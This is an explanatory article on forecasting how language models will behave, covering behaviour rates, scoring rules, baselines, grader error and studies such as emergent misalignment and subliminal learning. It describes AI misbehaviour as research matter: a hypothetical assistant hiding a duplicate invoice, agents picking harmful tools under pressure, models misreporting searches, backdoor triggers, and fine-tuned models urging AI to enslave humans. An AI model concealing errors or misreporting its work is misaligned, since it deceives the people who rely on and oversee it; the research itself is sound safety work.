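# Predicting what a language model will do before it is run

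## What does it mean to forecast a language model's behaviour?

Forecasting a language model's behaviour means stating, before the model runs in a given situation, what it will do or how often it will do it. A language model is a program that produces text; chatbots such as ChatGPT combine one or more language models with an interface and other software. Developers want forecasts because they must decide whether to train, release or restrict a model after seeing only a small part of what it will do. The model being forecast is called the target model, and the forecaster may be a person, another model, a fitted formula or the target model itself. Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, use "forecasting" rather than "predicting" because a neural network already makes predictions, in a technical sense, whenever it produces output.

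Suppose a company uses a language model as an office assistant, with access to its ledger and e-mail. A manager asks it for the quarterly sales report and adds that the figures have already gone to the board and should not change. While preparing the report, the assistant finds that someone entered a £40,000 invoice twice. Will it mention the error or leave it out?

### Sampling, and why behaviour is a rate

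A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the software around it draws one at random, which is called sampling. The probability of drawing token *i*, with score *z*ᵢ, is proportional to exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*), where *T* is a setting called the temperature. A low temperature favours the most likely tokens, and at zero the software always takes the top one. The model computes the next scores from the text so far, including the token just drawn, so one early difference can lead two runs to quite different outputs.

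On ordinary servers, a model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, which should remove the element of chance. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues gave a large open model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The texts differed because the server processes requests in batches whose size varies with the load. Batch size affects the order in which the chips add numbers, which changes how the results are rounded. When the researchers rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected it, all 1,000 texts were identical.

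That fix gives one fixed answer to one exact wording. A forecaster usually cares about a class of situations, and the assistant's behaviour can still vary with how the manager phrases the e-mail. So researchers usually study a behaviour rate, which is the share of runs or responses in which a model shows a given behaviour under given conditions. If the company ran the invoice case 100 times and the assistant left out the error in 17 of them, the measured rate of concealment would be 17%, with a standard error of about four percentage points.

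Researchers measure rates in much this way. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ask a model 200 multiple-choice questions for each kind of misbehaviour and sample 20 answers to each at temperature 1. One test in *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back, with a separate rate for each school or university subject. Other behaviours are far rarer. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study from OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations and set their threshold for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour at roughly 3 in 100,000. A hundred trial runs would have only about a 3 in 1,000 chance of showing a behaviour that rare.

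### What shapes the rate

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers make a model in stages. In pretraining, they expose a neural network to billions or trillions of examples and adjust its weights, the strengths of its internal connections, whenever it makes mistakes. This produces a base model with broad knowledge, which they then refine in post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, they reward the model for desirable outputs, judged by human preferences or by an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right.

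More choices follow after training. Whoever runs the product can write a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's message, or give the model worked examples. Developers can also add scaffolding, software that gives the model tools such as a web browser, a memory or a mailbox and lets it work through many steps towards a goal. The result is an agent, such as the office assistant.

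Examples of cheerful customer service might raise the rate of concealment, as might rewards from users who dislike bad news or a system prompt that asks for short, positive reports. But attempts to change a model's traits don't always work. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) tried to strengthen or weaken chosen traits in three models using system prompts, eight examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on 50 examples, and reinforcement learning. In 24 of 240 attempts, the targeted trait did not change by even the small minimum they had set. A forecast has to specify the whole setup (model, instructions and tools) because the same weights can produce a different rate under a different prompt.

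People usually learn about a model by running evaluations, which Chan's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* defines as tests for specific capabilities or tendencies. Users will put a released model in far more situations than any set of tests contains, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between test results and performance in real use. Forecasters try to predict how the model will behave in situations the tests don't cover, which is also why Chan wants developers' forecasts to inform decisions about oversight.

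### Can it, and will it?

Suppose the finished report does not mention the duplicate invoice. The assistant may not have noticed it, which would be a failure of capability, or it may have noticed the invoice and left it out, which would be a matter of propensity. Propensity is how readily a model behaves in a certain way, as distinct from whether it is able to. The manager cannot tell from the report alone which of these happened.

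*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gives an agent a task and two simulated tools, either of which would complete it. One tool is safe, and the other comes with an explicit warning about the harm it would do. The safe tool then returns errors, and the researchers add pressure such as a deadline or a shortage of money. The agent knows how to use both tools, so its choice reflects propensity rather than capability. That choice depended heavily on the harmful tool's name. OpenAI's o4-mini chose the tool in 15.8% of cases when its name sounded harmful and in 59.3% when the name sounded innocent, although the function and the warnings were the same. A propensity measured with one set of labels is therefore an unreliable guide to behaviour under another. For example, the office assistant might well refuse to use a tool named "hide error" but use the same tool if it were named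 "finalise ledger".

Capability and propensity also differ in shape. More of a capability never hurts, and the standard model in test theory gives the probability of success on a task as

P(success) = σ(*a*(*θ* − *b*)), with σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)),

where *θ* is the ability of whoever takes the test, *b* the difficulty of the task and *a* the steepness of the curve. With a propensity one can have too much or too little. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, therefore multiply two such curves,

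P(success) ∝ σ(*a*(*θ* − *l*)) · σ(*a*(*u* − *θ*)),

where *θ* is now the strength of the propensity, and *l* and *u* are the lower and upper limits of the band that suits the task. They rescale the product so that it reaches 1 in the middle of the band. One of their examples offers $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so a model that is too cautious takes the first, a reckless one takes the last, and both lose by it. An office assistant that hides errors sits below the band for candour, and one that writes to the whole board about every rounding difference sits above it.

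In their experiments, capability and propensity together predicted performance better than either did alone. The propensities were mild, such as a preference for red over blue, and the questions were deliberately easy, so it is unclear how well the method would work for something like concealment. Capability and propensity also can't be fully separated in practice. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes having a capability from showing it. Only the second can be observed in a test, so a model disinclined to look for errors will score like one that cannot find them.

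### From scaling laws to behaviour

Forecasting began with capabilities. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) described a paradox. A model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, fell along a smooth curve as developers added computing power, data and model size, so they could extrapolate it before paying for a larger model. Specific abilities did not follow a smooth curve. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion weights got under 1% of three-digit additions right, a version with 13 billion got 8%, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than single days. They added that because users can give a model any input, some of its behaviours stay unknown until someone happens to make the right request. However, in their own data,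 the toxicity of the models' text rose smoothly with size.

Since then, forecasts of specific abilities have improved. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits a curve directly from the amount of training computation to accuracy on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed curve with a neural network that extrapolates from a model's earlier scores. It predicts accuracy on 66 tasks with a mean error of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a conventional curve. But post-training now accounts for much of what a model does, and *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that it makes models with similar training budgets differ widely. The amount of computation is even less useful for predicting whether an assistant will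 admit an error. The larger change is that researchers now forecast propensities directly and check the forecasts against measured rates. Williams and colleagues finalised their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 before they looked at the data from real use.

### One run, a rate, or a change

A forecast about the office assistant could concern this quarter's report alone. In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) study such forecasts, using a second program to estimate the chance that a model will answer a particular prompt correctly. They argue that predictability matters as much for safety as the average score does. A driver can know when to take over from a self-driving system that fails often but only at night, but not from one that fails less often and at random. Randomness also limits how well anyone can forecast a single run. If the assistant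 conceals the error in 17% of runs of exactly this case, even a forecaster who knows everything about the case except the random draws can only put the chance of concealment at 17%. Forecasts of single runs do well where rates are near zero or one, or where they differ between situations in ways the forecaster can recognise.

The company needs to know the rate of concealment to decide whether to use the assistant at all, but it may need to know only the change in that rate to decide about an update. A forecast of 20% is close whether the update raises concealment from 17% to 23% or lowers it from 23% to 17%, so the company can't use it to predict the direction of the change. A forecaster can also predict a rise without knowing the rate. Williams and colleagues therefore judge the direction of their forecasts separately from the size of the rates.

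Almost any further training shifts a model a little, so forecasts need a threshold for what counts as a change. Chen and colleagues count a misbehaviour as having emerged only if its rate rises by a statistically significant amount and by more than harmless training data would move it in the same model. Hunter and colleagues study unintended changes, which they call spillover. They deliberately shift one trait and measure how far another moves. For instance, training a model to be more cooperative might alter how often it hides errors.

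### What a forecast can draw on

A forecast may be based on evidence from the model's training, its earlier behaviour, or a description of the scenario. Each kind of evidence leads to a different question about the invoice.

A forecaster who is given the training as evidence might be asked, *"The developer plans to fine-tune the assistant on these 1,000 customer-service conversations. What is the probability that it will then leave out the duplicate invoice significantly more often than before?"* Chen and colleagues pose thousands of questions in this form, each naming a target model, a set of training data and a kind of misbehaviour. The forecast comes before the training, while the developer can still change the data.

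A forecaster can also work from a scenario description, a written account of the situation, the instructions and the tools, and answer a question such as: *A manager wants a report whose figures "should not change", and the assistant has found a £40,000 invoice entered twice. In what share of runs will the report fail to mention the double entry?* The description can be brief or detailed. Blandfort and Pawar give some forecasters an abstract summary and others the exact test questions. For an agent, even the exact opening omits much of what the agent will respond to, because the later steps depend on what the tools return and what the agent has already done.

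A forecast can draw on the earlier behaviour of the same model or of other models: *In 400 past reports, the assistant left out 30 of its 120 unwelcome findings. Three other models, given the duplicate invoice, left it out in 5%, 12% and 20% of runs. How often will the assistant leave it out?* Blandfort and Pawar average the measured rates of other models to forecast the one they are studying. Williams and colleagues take past conversations between users and an older model and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Levy and colleagues use a single run, including the reasoning the model wrote before its answer, to estimate the chance that a second run would end in the same answer. All of these methods depend on judging how similar one model is to another, or how similar future requests will be to past ones.

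Many studies combine the sources. The forecasters in Chen and colleagues' tests read the training data and also learn how often the target model misbehaved before the training. Two forecasters who both give 17% for the invoice may have reached that figure in quite different ways, if one had only the training file and the other had watched the assistant handle a similar invoice the week before.

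## How is a forecast of model behaviour scored?

If two forecasters both put the chance of concealment at 17%, a single invoice won't show which of them to trust. The company would have to collect many forecasts from each and score them against what the assistant does. The right scoring method depends on whether they forecast single events ("this report will omit the error"), behaviour rates, or changes in rates.

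### Probabilities of single events

The most common score for yes-or-no events is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome:

Brier = (1/*N*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

Here *N* is the number of cases, *p*ᵢ is the forecast probability for case *i*, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if the behaviour occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.17 that the assistant will conceal the duplicate invoice scores 0.03 if it reports the invoice and 0.69 if it conceals it. Always forecasting 0.5 gives a score of 0.25 whatever happens.

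The logarithmic score, or log score, of a forecast probability *p* is −log *p* when the behaviour occurs and −log(1 − *p*) when it does not. Its main difference from the Brier score is that the penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit, whereas the Brier penalty for one case can't exceed 1. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 13.8 if a behaviour occurs after a forecast of one in a million, and infinite if the forecast was zero.

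With both scores, the best policy is to report what one believes. Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability is *q* but reports *p*. The Brier score they should expect is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term does not depend on the report, and the first is smallest when *p* = *q*. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if a forecaster can get the best expected score only by reporting their true belief. Absolute error, |*p* − *y*|, is not strictly proper. Someone who believes there is a 30% chance of concealment expects a penalty of 0.42 if they report 30%, but only 0.30 if they report zero. A company that paid its forecasters by absolute error would reward them for reporting zero for any misbehaviour they thought less than 50% likely.

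Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting their honest probabilities, but a forecaster who wants to come first in a ranking may still gain by gambling. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of questions about American politics in 2025, asked in 2023. A forecaster who picks a winner for the presidential election and answers every other question as if that candidate will win has an even chance of an excellent total, and so is more likely to come first than someone who hedges honestly. The answers to questions about models can be correlated in the same way. The 426 test questions that Chen and colleagues use come from only 27 combinations of a model and a training dataset, so a few good or bad guesses about particular training runs could shift the overall score.

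### Ranking, calibration and yes-or-no calls

Sometimes the forecaster's ordering is all that matters, for instance when a team has time to audit only the ten riskiest cases. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a forecaster ranks a random case where the behaviour occurred above a random case where it did not:

AUROC = P(*p*⁺ > *p*⁻) + ½ P(*p*⁺ = *p*⁻),

where *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ are the forecasts for the two cases. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. If a forecaster halved every probability, AUROC would not change.

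AUROC can mislead when it combines different kinds of question. Some types of misbehaviour appear after training far more often than others. In Chen and colleagues' data, a forecaster that knows only these base rates gets an AUROC of 0.713 across all cases. Within any one type, it gives every dataset the same number, so it gets exactly 0.500 and can't help a developer choose the safer of two datasets.

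Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, the assistant conceals the error in about 20% of the cases to which they gave 20%. To measure this, researchers sort the forecasts into bins, often ten of equal width, and compute the expected calibration error,

ECE = Σ (*n*_b/*N*) |*p̄*_b − *ȳ*_b|,

where bin *b* holds *n*_b forecasts with mean *p̄*_b, and the event occurred in a share *ȳ*_b of them. A Brier score can hide differences in calibration. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, had language models forecast world events. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were almost equally accurate, but their calibration errors were 0.110 and 0.058.

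However, a forecaster can be well calibrated without distinguishing the cases where a behaviour occurs from those where it doesn't. Suppose the behaviour occurs in half of all cases. A forecaster who always says 0.5 has a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.25. One who gives 0.9 to every case where it occurs and 0.1 to every other case is clearly more useful, with a Brier score of 0.01, but has a calibration error of 0.1. Paleka and colleagues warn for this reason that calibration can penalise useful forecasting.

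When the decision is only whether to go ahead, one can convert each probability to a yes or no and count the correct answers. Plain accuracy is misleading if the behaviour is uncommon. It occurred in about 22% of Chen and colleagues' test cases, so always answering "no" would be right 78% of the time. Balanced accuracy averages the share of positive cases and the share of negative cases that the forecaster identifies correctly, so always answering "no" scores 50%. Chen and colleagues achieve the same effect by resampling their cases until half are positive. The score depends on the probability threshold for a "yes", so they set the threshold on separate cases. Balanced accuracy also treats forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 as the same answer if both are above the threshold.

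### Rates, changes and rare behaviours

For behaviour rates, a common measure is the correlation across conditions. In Blandfort and Pawar's pushback test, for example, each school or university subject is a condition. With forecasts *f*ᵢ and measured rates *y*ᵢ, Pearson's correlation is

*r* = Σ(*f*ᵢ − *f̄*)(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*) / √[Σ(*f*ᵢ − *f̄*)² · Σ(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*)²].

The correlation between the forecast rates *f*ᵢ and the observed rates *y*ᵢ is high when the forecaster knows in which conditions the behaviour is more common, but it doesn't measure whether the overall level is right. A forecaster who put every rate at a tenth of its true value would still get a perfect 1. Blandfort and Pawar therefore also report the mean absolute error, (1/*C*) Σ|*f*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ| over *C* conditions, and the signed bias, (1/*C*) Σ(*f*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ), which is negative when a forecaster understates the rates. They give a constant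 forecast a correlation of zero because it doesn't rank the conditions. Each of their correlations uses only 7 to 33 conditions, so they draw their conclusions from averages over many models and tests.

Hunter and colleagues forecast changes in traits and score the forecasts with Spearman's correlation, which applies Pearson's formula to ranks so that a few huge changes can't dominate the score. But ranks don't show whether a trait rose or fell, so a forecaster who predicted that every trait would rise could still get a perfect score if every trait fell, as long as the predicted order was right.

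Rare behaviours need a different measure. OpenAI's researchers tracked "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. For GPT-5.4 they forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and later measured 35.2. The gap is about 0.03 percentage points, and the squared error is roughly one in ten million, which looks superb. Williams and colleagues therefore describe their errors with a symmetric multiplicative error,

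max(*r*₁/*r*₂, *r*₂/*r*₁),

where *r*₁ is the forecast rate and *r*₂ the measured one. Here it comes to 21. To avoid dividing by zero when a behaviour never appears, they estimate each rate from *K* cases in *N* responses as (*K* + ½)/(*N* + 1).

This measure counts an underestimate and an overestimate as equally bad, although for a dangerous behaviour they rarely are. It also takes no account of how few cases lie behind a rate. A behaviour with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 could easily appear twice in one sample of 100,000 responses and not at all in the next. After smoothing, the two estimates differ by a factor of five although nothing has changed. For their formal tests Williams and colleagues use the log score in its binomial form,

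−[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)],

which is proper and takes the sample size into account. But when one averages it over several behaviours, the common ones dominate. Their forecast for extremist content was too low by a factor of 3.5, and their forecast for fabricated facts by a factor of 2.5. Because fabrication is so much more common, the smaller miss costs about 40 times as much.

### Better than what?

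A Brier score of 0.134 sounds good, but it could be poor if the cases were easy. Gneiting and Raftery point out that average scores are directly comparable only when they refer to the same set of situations, because some situations are more predictable than others. Meteorologists deal with this by comparing a forecaster with a simple reference forecast. Their skill score is

skill = (*S*_forecast − *S*_reference) / (*S*_perfect − *S*_reference),

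which for the Brier score, where perfection is zero, reduces to 1 − Brier/Brier_reference. Perfect forecasts have a skill of 1, the reference has 0, and anything worse than the reference is negative.

Forecasts of yes-or-no events are naturally compared with the base rate, which is how often the outcome occurs across comparable cases. If 22% of cases are positive, always forecasting 0.22 gives a Brier score of 0.22 × 0.78, or about 0.172. The last two rows below show forecasters that Chen and colleagues tested.

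| Forecaster | Brier score | Skill against the base rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.250 | −0.46 | 0.5 |
| Always 0 | 0.220 | −0.28 | 0.5 |
| Always 0.22 | 0.172 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Fitted formula | 0.134 | 0.22 | 0.801 |
| Language model given the same four inputs | 0.206 | −0.20 | 0.785 |

The language model ordered the cases almost as well as the formula did, but its probabilities were so far off that anyone who took them at face value would have done better with the constant. Skill also depends heavily on the choice of reference. Against a constant 0.5, the formula would have a skill of 0.46, more than double its skill against the base rate. (Nobody knows the base rate of the test cases in advance, but always forecasting the rate from the earlier cases, about 25%, would have scored practically the same.) As Gneiting and Raftery note, skill scores are generally not proper even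 when the underlying score is, although for the Brier score the gain from hedging fades as the number of forecasts grows.

For a new version of an existing model, the obvious baseline is the rate at which the previous version showed the behaviour. This baseline is hard to beat because most behaviours don't change much between versions. Williams and colleagues' forecasts beat it for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour they studied, but their average log score was no better (*p* = 0.66).

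A third baseline is the cross-model mean, the average of other models' measured rates. In Blandfort and Pawar's study of nine behavioural tests, it correlated with the target model's rates at 0.53, without using any information about that model. A model that predicted its own behaviour with a correlation of 0.4 would do worse than this baseline, so its score alone would be weak evidence of self-knowledge. The cross-model mean requires someone to have already run the other models on the same test, so it can be a demanding standard for a forecaster who has only a description to work from.

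### Randomness in the model, ignorance in the forecaster

The formula for the expected Brier score, (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), also separates two sources of error. If *q* is the model's true rate in a given situation, the first term measures the forecaster's error and the second measures the model's randomness. Suppose the office assistant conceals an error in 30% of runs, at random. A perfect forecaster says 0.3 every time and still scores 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 on average when judged on single runs. The same forecast has zero error when judged against the rate.

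Suppose instead that the assistant always conceals errors from one manager, who requests 30% of the reports, and never from anyone else. A forecaster who hasn't noticed this and says 0.3 every time also scores 0.21, but someone who knew the pattern could score zero. Since a score of 0.21 can arise in either case, one has to run each situation many times to find out whether its outcome varies.

Chen and colleagues similarly simulated asking their test questions again and found that about 2.2% of their yes-or-no outcomes would have changed. Randomness in the answers can therefore account for at most about 0.02 of the best forecaster's score of 0.134. The rest comes from things the forecaster did not know, or from chance in training, which asking the questions again cannot reveal.

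Measured rates also vary by chance, so even a forecaster who knew every true rate would not match them exactly. The noise ceiling is the best score such a forecaster could reach. Blandfort and Pawar estimate it by simulation for each combination of a model and a test. They use the measured rate and number of samples in each condition to randomly generate two new sets of results, then correlate the two sets. They repeat this 300 times and average the correlations. This average is the reliability of the measurement, and its square root is the ceiling.

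The ceiling is the square root of the reliability because, if each set of results correlates with the true rates at *c*, two independent sets correlate with each other at *c*². With a reliability of 0.64, a perfect forecaster would reach a correlation of 0.8, and one who reaches 0.4 has achieved half the possible correlation. The simulation tends to set the ceiling too high, especially where the true rates hardly differ, because it starts from measured rates, which already contain noise.

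Blandfort and Pawar exclude combinations with a reliability below 0.5. They also exclude nine in which the model never misbehaved, because a correlation can't be computed without variation. Several of the nine involve the newest models. A forecast of no misbehaviour in these cases would have been exactly right, but it can't be scored by correlation.

Hunter and colleagues estimate the predictable part of fine-tuning spillover more roughly, using its correlation of about 0.69 between one model and another. This correlation measures how much the models have in common, so a forecaster who knew something particular about the target model could do better.

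### Fixing the forecast before the outcome

A researcher who has seen the results can always find a method that would have predicted them. Registering the forecasts, scoring rule and baselines in advance prevents this. Williams and colleagues filed their predictions for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They improved their method and filed new predictions on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

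Publicly registering the baseline before seeing the data made it much easier to spot an error that favoured the new method. The baseline used the previous model's rates, but it listed the rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 responses instead of the correct 267.7. The new method's average score was better than the baseline's with the wrong number and worse with the right one. The researchers reported both results.

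Forecasting methods fitted to examples need a further safeguard, because they may do well only on cases similar to those examples. Chen and colleagues fit their formula on 12 weaker models and score it on 5 stronger ones, trained on datasets they did not use for fitting. If they had also used a test dataset for fitting, with another model, the formula could have captured the fact that this dataset was harmful and repeated that answer in the test.

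This choice changed which method looked best. On new datasets but familiar models, more flexible methods reached an AUROC of up to 0.95, compared with 0.92 for the simple formula. On the stronger, unfamiliar models, they fell to between 0.74 and 0.77, below the formula's 0.79. Scores also varied by chance with which models and datasets were held out. When Chen and colleagues drew these at random 200 times, the formula's AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90.

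### Leaked answers

Researchers often test forecasters on past events because waiting for new ones is slow, but the forecaster may already have information about the outcome. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes how language models recall outcomes from their training data. It finds that instructing models to ignore information from after the supposed forecast date doesn't work, because they can't reliably identify which information that is. Paleka and colleagues found that developers' published cutoff dates for training data are unreliable, and that search engines restricted to results from before a given date still returned pages with later information.

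The choice of question can also give away the answer. In 2021, it was an open question whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster who is asked this in a 2025 test can infer that the answer is no, because the examiner already knows the result and she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues estimate that at least 10% of the questions in one set were trivial for similar reasons. Questions taken from published experiments on models probably have a related bias, since researchers are more likely to write up an experiment that found an effect.

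Wang and colleagues pose all their questions as of 1 July 2026, after the training cutoffs of the models they test, and screen every web page for later information. They also test the models without search. The best scored 55 on an index where always forecasting 0.5 scores 50, so there was little sign that the models remembered the outcomes. For forecasts of model behaviour, an easier safeguard is to ask about a model that nobody has yet trained or released, because no result exists for the forecaster to have read.

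### Who decides what the model did?

For large samples, another language model, called a judge or grader, usually classifies each response as concealment or not. Its mistakes matter most for rare behaviours. If a judge catches a share *s* of true cases and wrongly flags a share *f* of other responses, a true rate *r* will appear as *sr* + *f*(1 − *r*). For example, if a behaviour occurs 35 times in 100,000 responses, and the judge catches 90% of cases and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other responses, the measured rate is about 131 per 100,000, nearly four times the true rate.

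A forecast can score well and still misstate how often a behaviour occurs if the forecast and the outcome both depend on the same grader. Williams and colleagues use the same set of graders before and after release so that the two rates are comparable, and they say that their rates refer to what those graders flag. If the graders missed a subtle form of deception both times, the forecast and the outcome would agree, but both would be too low.

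Several studies partly address the problems of relying on a judge. Hunter and colleagues check their judge against reference cases and discard responses that carry no evidence about the trait being tested. Blandfort and Pawar don't let any model grade itself, and in some tests they need no judge because software can record whether an agent used a forbidden tool. Chen and colleagues avoid judging free text by using multiple-choice questions with one misaligned answer each. This makes the outcome exact, but the forecast then covers only which option a model picks, and a model that picks the honest option in a quiz might still leave a duplicate invoice out of its report.

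## How well do researchers foresee the results of experiments on models?

Researchers who train and test models know how models are made and have seen many earlier results. The usual evidence that they still don't forecast well is a list of experiments whose results almost nobody expected. Hunter and colleagues write that the field has "repeatedly been surprised" by how models generalise from their training. The best-known surprise dates from early 2025.

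### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's stronger models, on 6,000 examples in which a user who seemed inexperienced asked for code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. After this training, the model sometimes behaved badly on subjects unrelated to programming. Evans gives examples in *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, a 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. The model suggested sleeping pills to a bored user, listed leading Nazis when asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, and wrote that AI should enslave humans. The team called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad misbehaviour that appears after training on narrowly flawed data.

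The team then varied the data to find the cause. The misalignment disappeared when they replaced the insecure code with secure code, and mostly disappeared when they kept the insecure code but had the user request it for a computer security class. When the model learned to write insecure code only in response to a trigger in the prompt, it gave misaligned answers only when the trigger was present. The blogger thezvi mentions in *On Emergent Misalignment* that training on numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, instead of code also produced some misalignment.

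Evans's tentative explanation is that fine-tuning changes the character the model plays. Internet text contains many generally bad characters and hardly any who are honest about everything except Python code, so a generally bad character is the more likely fit for the new data.

Even the affected models gave misaligned answers only some of the time. GPT-4o did so about half the time when asked what it would do as ruler of the world, but only about 5% of the time when asked for three thoughts about humans and AIs. Rates also varied between models trained on the same data, and weaker models were much less affected. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen-Coder-32B, an open model trained on the insecure code, gave misaligned answers 6% of the time and incoherent ones 33% of the time. The same data did not misalign the ordinary chat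 version of that model.

### What researchers had expected

Before publishing, the team surveyed researchers who did not know the results, asking how surprising each item on a long list of possible results would be. The list included the real results and other plausible ones. According to Evans's announcement, which thezvi quotes, the researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

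Evans described this outcome in words, without giving scores, and later called it a "little survey". Even scores would not have measured accuracy, because a rating of surprise is not a probability. Someone who gives each of ten independent outcomes a 10% chance should expect about one of them to happen, and may still be surprised when it does.

The survey is better evidence against the claim, made in hindsight, that the result was obvious. Several people said this after publication, and Evans could reply that researchers asked beforehand had not expected the result. One commentator, Colin Fraser, had predicted that interfering with some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways. thezvi accepts that the prediction was correct but gives it little credit because it did not specify what would change.

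People found the follow-up results easier to forecast. Soon after publication, thezvi discussed possible follow-ups with Claude 3.7, which gave an 85% chance that the effect would also appear in a base model (one without post-training), and it does. Turner and colleagues then produced the effect on purpose with three new datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time and were coherent in 99% of responses. Much of the original surprise therefore came from gaps in researchers' knowledge, more than from randomness in the models.

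Developers who knew about the effect still did not foresee every instance of it. Anthropic trains "helpful-only" models for internal use, which answer harmful requests so that it can measure dangerous capabilities. Evans told 80,000 Hours in mid-2026 that some of these models had recently turned out to be somewhat misaligned, and that Anthropic had neither intended nor realised this.

It is also unclear exactly what a forecaster in 2025 should have predicted. Turner and colleagues ask eight open-ended questions and count an answer as misaligned if a GPT-4o judge scores it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the resulting rate of misaligned answers depends on the judge, the threshold and the choice of questions, and that models with similar rates can misbehave in quite different ways. A commenter on Turner and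 colleagues' post raised a related objection to the original study, reporting that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 20% of the questions the team had selected but only 5.7% of the time on questions it had registered in advance, and that a version trained merely to comply with harmful requests scored 5.2% on the preregistered questions.

Small features of the data can also affect results. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few well-behaved examples at first seemed to erase the misalignment almost immediately. The researchers traced most of this effect to a difference in response length. When they matched the lengths without changing the meaning, they could misalign and realign the models repeatedly. Even a forecaster who fully understood emergent misalignment could have predicted the result of that experiment incorrectly.

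### Owls, dictators and well-behaved robots

Evans's group has produced several other surprises, which Qureshi (2026) summarises. In work on subliminal learning, the researchers trained a model to prefer owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed any numbers associated with owls and trained a second model on the rest. The second model came to prefer owls too. The effect was strongest when both models descended from the same base model. The proposed explanation is that the new preference slightly changes the first model's weights, which changes the numbers it produces. A second model that starts from similar weights and learns to imitate those numbers moves part of the way towards the same preference. Developers often train cheaper models on the output of larger ones, so a trait could spread through data that looks meaningless.

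Another experiment fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless biographical facts, such as a favourite soup or composer. No single fact identified anyone, but together they matched Adolf Hitler. The model then gave its name as Hitler and expressed his political views, although the training data contained no politics. The same method worked with American presidents, including early and less famous ones.

Evans concedes that a person who looked through the 90 facts might guess whom they described, so a careful forecaster could have foreseen at least the change of identity. But nobody could find any sign of owls by reading the numbers. To predict the owl result, a forecaster would need to know where the numbers came from and how the two models were related.

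OpenAI reported the opposite kind of surprise, in which an expected effect largely failed to appear. Earlier in 2026, Tice and colleagues had found that training a model on invented documents about well-behaved AI made it choose better actions, while documents about misbehaving AI made it choose worse ones. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a test of this idea on a model about the size of its o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about aligned AI, another on 230,000 about misaligned AI, and a third on neither. All three then received the same reasoning training and no safety training.

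On multiple-choice questions resembling the documents, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found. On more realistic conversations, the two models with extra documents mostly scored about the same, and at least as well as the third. The model trained on stories of misbehaviour even did better on a benchmark of concern for human well-being, while the one trained on good examples did better on a blackmail scenario. When the models worked as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

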